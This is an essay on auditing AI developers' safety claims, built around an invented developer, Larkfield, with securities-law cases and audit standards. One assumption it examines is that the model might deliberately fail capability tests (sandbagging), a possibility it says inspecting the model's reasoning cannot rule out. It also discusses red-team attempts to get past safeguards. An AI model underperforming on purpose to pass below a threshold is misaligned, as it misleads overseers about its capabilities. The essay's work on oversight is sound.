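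The ruling concerns documents that companies file when they sell shares. Most risk reports are not such documents, although Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit later applied the test to an auditor in *New England Carpenters Guaranteed Annuity and Pension Funds v. AmTrust* (2024). Investors alleged that partners at the accounting firm BDO had signed an audit opinion on the insurer AmTrust before completing the necessary checks, and had then covered this up. BDO had written that it believed its audits provided a reasonable basis for its opinion. The court held that a reasonable investor would take this to mean that BDO had made a meaningful inquiry, and it allowed the claim to proceed.

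An article in the Accounting Policy & Practice Report (2015) had argued for a narrower rule, under which auditors are liable only if they disbelieve their opinion or leave out information that auditing standards require. No binding standard lists what an AI auditor must disclose, so under that rule the auditor could leave out almost anything without being liable. The broader test is a better guide to honesty, however widely it applies in law.

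### Defining the claim

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, wants to publish this claim about its Model L: "For the next six months, our model will stay below our threshold and our safeguards will be sufficient." Larkfield's threshold is 50% on a test of 250 tasks, and the model scored 38%. Hired testers tried 3,000 times to get past the safeguards and failed every time.

The auditor cannot accept the claim as it stands, because "sufficient" has no definition. Larkfield first proposes to define it as stopping all attackers, but nobody has evidence about attacks that nobody has invented. The two sides agree on something narrower before the testing starts, and the opinion opens with it:

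> Larkfield claims that, until 15 July 2027, Model L will stay below its threshold and its safeguards will be sufficient. "Below the threshold" means that the model would solve fewer than 125 of the 250 tasks in Larkfield's test with any prompts and tools available to customers. "Sufficient" means that people using the 30 attack methods in Appendix B would get detailed help with a biological weapon in fewer than 1% of attempts. Larkfield fixed both definitions before it tested the model. We did not examine whether they are strict enough, whether someone could steal the model, or how the safeguards would perform against other attacks.

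Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. The auditor should also insist that Larkfield include its definition of "sufficient" in the claim itself. Otherwise many readers would assume that the safeguards stop all attacks, and the auditor would be helping to mislead them.

### Facts, assumptions and inference

The first part of the opinion gives reasonable assurance on facts:

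> In our opinion, the following statements are correct in all material respects. Larkfield ran the full test on the version of Model L that it sells, and the model solved 95 tasks (38%). Testers made 3,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, 100 with each listed method, and none succeeded. The safeguards screened all customer traffic from 1 July to 31 December 2026.

The auditor can check all of this by repeating tests and comparing records. If repeated attempts with a method are independent, the 3,000 failures imply that the average success rate of the listed methods is below about 0.1%, well under Larkfield's limit of 1%. The failures provide little evidence about unlisted methods.

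The second part gives limited assurance on what Larkfield has assumed:

> Larkfield's conclusion depends on three assumptions: (A) until 15 July, no prompts or tools available to customers will raise the model's score by 12 points or more; (B) the model did not deliberately fail tasks in the test; and (C) Larkfield will keep safeguards at least as strict as the version we tested running on all customer traffic. Based on the work described in Appendix C, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that these assumptions are not a reasonable basis for the conclusion. We did all the work we considered useful, and the available evidence does not support stronger assurance.

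Readers learn from the last two sentences that paying for more work would not produce a firmer answer. The evidence for each assumption is different. For B, the auditor can search the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, but finding none does not rule it out. Assumption C concerns Larkfield's own plans, so the auditor can find out who can switch the safeguards off and whether anyone would notice.

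The third part covers the reasoning, and the fourth covers the future:

> In our opinion, Larkfield's conclusion follows from these facts and assumptions. We do not predict whether Model L will stay below the threshold or whether the safeguards will keep working. Model L could reach the threshold, or the safeguards could fail, even if Larkfield's assumptions were reasonable on the date of this opinion.

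The inference is simple enough to support a positive opinion. A score of 38% plus a gain of less than 12 points stays below 50%, and safeguards that remain as strict as the tested version should stop the listed attacks about as often as that version did.

### The assumption that matters most

So far the opinion has the same structure as an auditor's report on a forecast. It is accurate but could still mislead by omission, because readers do not know how close assumption A is to failing. The auditor therefore adds:

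> Assumption A matters most. Our team spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools and raised the score to 113 tasks (45%), with most of the gain in the first week. The model would reach the threshold with another 12 tasks. Two of Larkfield's seven specialists expect customers to manage this before July, and the other five do not. We consider both views reasonable.

This paragraph belongs near the top of the published opinion, since a busy reader may not get past the first page. It also changes what the 38% means. Someone who saw only the original score would think the model had 12 points to spare, but the auditor's team cut that margin by 7 points in two weeks.

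Larkfield might object that companies need not disclose every dissenting voice. An auditor could reasonably leave out one employee's doubts about a minor assumption. But unlike the junior lawyer in the court's example, Larkfield's two specialists are experts on the exact question that decides the claim, and they make up more than a quarter of those it asked. Brundage and colleagues also want the company's responses to an audit on the record, so that readers can see its objections and how the auditor dealt with them. If Larkfield thinks the auditor's team used unrealistic tools, the report should include that complaint.

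### Date, expiry and redactions

> We completed our work on 15 January 2027, and our opinion applies as of that date. It expires on 15 April 2027 unless we repeat the tests and renew it. It lapses earlier if Larkfield changes the model or weakens its safeguards, if any customer traffic bypasses the safeguards, or if anyone solves 120 tasks (48%) with prompts and tools that customers can obtain. Larkfield has agreed to publish notice of any of these events within two working days of learning of it.

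ISAE 3400 requires an auditor to date a report on a forecast with the day the auditor finished the work, but it sets no expiry date. An opinion on an AI safety claim needs one because the claim's assumptions can fail quickly. If assumption A had a 5% chance of failing each month, the chance of it failing would be about 14% over three months and 26% over six. Larkfield can still make its claim for six months, but the auditor supports it for only three months at a time.

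The auditor chose 48% as the trigger because an opinion that lapsed at 50% would stay in force until the claim was already false. A much lower trigger would cause too many false alarms. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI system should require a new review, so the opinion has to specify its own threshold. They cite precedents from other fields, such as aviation, where an organisation that no longer meets the requirements because of a change must apply to amend its approval.

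Larkfield will also want to keep some of the evidence confidential:

> Larkfield removed the text of the attacks and details of its training methods from the public version of this opinion. Our conclusion on assumption B depends significantly on the training details, but none of our other conclusions depends significantly on the removed material. Larkfield's board and the regulator have the full version.

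A reader can now put less weight on assumption B without distrusting everything else. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company be allowed to publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair, and that an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings, so both the firm and a named person should sign this opinion.

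### When one fact changes

The next table changes one fact at a time and gives the auditor's response.

| Changed fact | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Screening records for one group of customers are missing for two weeks in October | Qualifies the opinion on screening, making an exception for those two weeks |
| Most of the screening records are missing | Disclaims an opinion on screening |
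| The safeguards did not run on contractors' traffic, and Larkfield will not correct its statement | Gives an adverse opinion on that statement |
| Larkfield's published claim omits how close assumption A is to failing | Gives a qualified or adverse opinion, or withdraws |
| Larkfield will not confirm its assumptions in writing | Qualifies or disclaims the opinion |
| Larkfield will not let the auditor try other prompts and tools | Disclaims an opinion on the conclusion, or withdraws |
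| The auditor's team solves 130 tasks (52%) | Gives an adverse opinion on the conclusion, or withdraws |
| After seeing the score of 45%, Larkfield asks the auditor to drop assumption A from the audit | Refuses, and withdraws if Larkfield insists |

The first two rows differ in scale. Under the 2012 version of AUASB's standard, since replaced, auditors had to qualify a conclusion when a problem was material but limited, and disclaim a conclusion or give an adverse one when the problem was material and pervasive. Two missing weeks of records affect one sentence, but losing most of the records would also weaken assumption C, because the best evidence that Larkfield will keep its safeguards running is that it has done so before. The auditor would then have to reconsider the conclusion as well.

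Larkfield could avoid the adverse opinion in the third row by rewriting its statement to exclude contractors. The auditor would check the new statement and could then give a positive opinion. But the safeguard would still have missed a whole group of users, which is a reason to doubt assumption C. Readers should also learn that Larkfield changed the statement only after the auditor objected.

A score of 52% would mean that the claim was wrong, since Model L could already cross the threshold with better prompts. But an adverse opinion on the conclusion would not mean that the model was dangerous. Larkfield could announce the crossing, strengthen its safeguards, and receive a favourable opinion from the auditor on a claim that it had done both.

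The auditor's opinion can also change if the framework's criterion changes, even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose Larkfield's framework required the whole 95% confidence interval to be below 50%. The original score of 38% would pass, because its interval is 32% to 44%. The score of 45% would fail, because its interval is about 39% to 51%. The auditor would then have to give an adverse opinion or withdraw, based on the same test results that supported the favourable opinion.

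Refusals of access are harder to handle. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. That is a sensible deterrent, since a company that expected a good result would have less reason to refuse. But the inference doesn't justify an adverse opinion, because the auditor has not found that Model L crosses the threshold. The auditor could disclaim an opinion and add, "Larkfield refused to let us try other prompts and gave no good reason. Readers should not assume that the result would have been favourable."

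In the last row, Larkfield tries to change the engagement after seeing an awkward result. Under AUASB's 2012 standard, auditors may not accept new terms without a reasonable justification, and they may not disregard evidence they obtained before the change. If the client will not let them finish the original work, they must withdraw where the law allows it and consider whether they have a duty to tell anyone else. An AI auditor should write a duty to tell others into the contract, because otherwise the public might never hear about the 45%.

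### Expiry and withdrawal

An opinion can also stop being reliable after publication. Suppose a new tool comes out on 1 March and a customer uses it to solve 126 tasks. The opinion lapses, but it was correct in January, so the auditor has nothing to retract. Suppose instead that the auditor learns on 1 March that Larkfield's staff had solved 126 tasks with ordinary tools in December and did not disclose it. Assumption A had already failed when the auditor signed, so the auditor should publicly withdraw the opinion and explain why, even though the auditor may have done nothing wrong.

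Australian auditors have a partial model for this. Under the 2012 standard, if an auditor signs a report and then learns something that might have changed it before, for example, the shares are issued, the auditor must discuss it with the company. If the company does not deal with the problem, the auditor must revoke consent to include the report in the offer document. An AI auditor could keep a similar right to revoke consent while its opinion is in force. If it did revoke consent, Larkfield would have to remove the opinion from its website and risk report.

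Leaving a defective opinion in place can itself be misleading. According to the complaint against BDO, the firm's staff finished the missing audit work after signing the opinion and decided it needed no revision, but they did not correct the records to show when they had done the work. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that BDO's statement that it had followed auditing standards remained misleading.

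### Giving a probability

The auditor could instead write, "We estimate a 15% to 35% chance that Model L will reach the threshold by 15 July." An insurer that would lose £20 million if this happened could then calculate an expected loss of £3 million to £7 million. It could not calculate one from "nothing has come to our attention."

Estimates also build a record that people can check. An auditor who made ten estimates a year for similar models would have 30 after three years, which would give some evidence of their accuracy. If the true chance of crossing a threshold in such cases is 10%, about 3 of the 30 models will cross theirs, and if it is 30%, about 9 will.

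Readers may assume that a numerical range rests on more careful work than it does. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that a reasonable person would expect more investigation behind "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" than behind a belief that supplies are adequate. If the auditors settled on a range in an afternoon's discussion, it could mislead readers even if the auditors sincerely believed it. They should therefore explain how they chose both ends of the range, as ISAE 3400 expects companies to do when they forecast a range.

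An auditor who estimates a probability is also making a forecast, which someone else would have to check. For now, the estimate would fit best in a separate section after the opinion, labeled as the auditor's own judgment.

### Reporting procedures without a conclusion

A more cautious auditor could report agreed-upon procedures:

> We ran Larkfield's test on Model L on 11 January, and the model solved 95 of 250 tasks. We repeated 300 of the 3,000 attacks, and none succeeded. We express no conclusion.

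This resembles what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, calls replication testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The forum reports that outside assessors who repeat a test sometimes find mistakes in the original, or find that small changes to the prompts alter the results. Most assessors repeat only some of the tests, concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The repeated results are unlikely to match the originals exactly, because a model does not respond the same way every time.

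A report like this is cheap, and nobody has to define "sufficient". Its weakness is that Larkfield chooses the procedures. If Larkfield did not ask anyone to try raising the score, readers would not learn that two weeks of work raises it to 45%, even though every sentence in the report could be true. This kind of report works better when the reader chooses the checks. For example, an insurer that knows exactly what it wants to verify may not need the auditor's conclusion.

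### Writing a critique

A third form is the reasoned critique, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The Frontier Model Forum calls something similar "holistic review". Reviewers trace a developer's reasoning from the evidence to its conclusion, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. For Larkfield, a critic might write that the model is probably below the threshold today, but that the company argued this poorly because it never tried better prompts.

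A government deciding how worried to be may find that sentence more useful than anything else in the audit, though an auditor's opinion has no good place for it. A critic can also discuss whether 50% was a sensible threshold, which Larkfield's auditor explicitly declined to do. But a critique is harder to use in a contract or a law. A hospital can require its suppliers to have an unmodified opinion that is still in force, but a "mostly favourable critique" would be hard to require because two critics might mean different things by it.

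The forum thinks such reviews work best when reviewers and developers discuss problems as they go. This probably improves the developer's argument, but it can leave reviewers judging an argument they helped to write. Reviewers can reduce this problem by publishing their comments on the first draft. Larkfield could commission both an opinion on its narrow claims and a critique of the framework behind them, preferably from different people.

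### Whether the caveats leave anything

A sceptic could point out how much Larkfield's auditor declined to assure. The auditor did not say that the threshold was strict enough, that the model would stay below it, or that the safeguards would stop a new attack. It assured only a score, a count of failed attacks, some screening records and an addition sum, yet Larkfield can advertise that an independent auditor has examined its safety claims. Justice Scalia had a similar doubt about hedging. He asked whether speakers would now have to write "In my highly tentative estimation", when "in my estimation" already tells listeners that the speaker is unsure.

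One reply to the sceptic is that an opinion has content if different facts could have prevented the auditor from giving it. The table of changed facts lists eight such facts, some of them realistic. For example, Anthropic's classifiers missed its contractors' traffic for eleven months, so no auditor could correctly have given a positive opinion that they screened everything during that time. The sceptic would be right about an opinion that every developer could obtain, whatever its records showed.

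Caveats also differ in how informative they are. An official who reads that another 12 tasks would take Model L to the threshold could act on it, for example by asking Larkfield to repeat the test every month. "Actual results may differ" is less useful because it is true of any prediction. If a warning would fit an opinion on any developer, the auditor can either make it specific or keep it very short.

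The BDO case also offers some support for standard wording. In August 2023, the court dismissed the claim against BDO because the firm's statement that it had followed auditing standards was only standardised language. The Securities and Exchange Commission urged the judges to reconsider, arguing that a deficient certification exposes investors to a hidden risk even if nobody can link it to a particular error in the accounts (Cahill Gordon, 2025). The court reversed its decision in October 2024, reasoning that BDO could not have given a clean opinion without the statement and that its absence would have alerted investors. Carlton Fields' *Justices' BDO Denial May Allow for Increased Auditor Liability* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear BDO's appeal, so the decision stands.

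The precedent is of limited help to AI auditors. The court was deciding what investors must allege at the start of a lawsuit. The sentence at issue also described BDO's own work, so the case supports the factual parts of Larkfield's opinion more than the part about assumptions. Moreover, a missing standard sentence is a warning only to readers who expect it, and few readers of Larkfield's opinion will know what to expect. If audit reports followed a standard structure, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, readers would gradually learn what to look for.

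The sceptic is still right about advertising, because Larkfield could print "independently assured" above its claim and mention the 12 tasks only in an appendix. The auditor should allow Larkfield to quote the opinion only together with the paragraph on assumption A, and should revoke consent if Larkfield quotes it without that paragraph.

Auditors may also add vague warnings to protect themselves. Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to decline work on the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, and propose legal protection for those who follow established good practice. Vague warnings would protect auditors less well. Under the *Omnicare* test, the safest course is to disclose what the opinion rests on. Larkfield's auditor would therefore publish the score of 45% and the two specialists' doubts.
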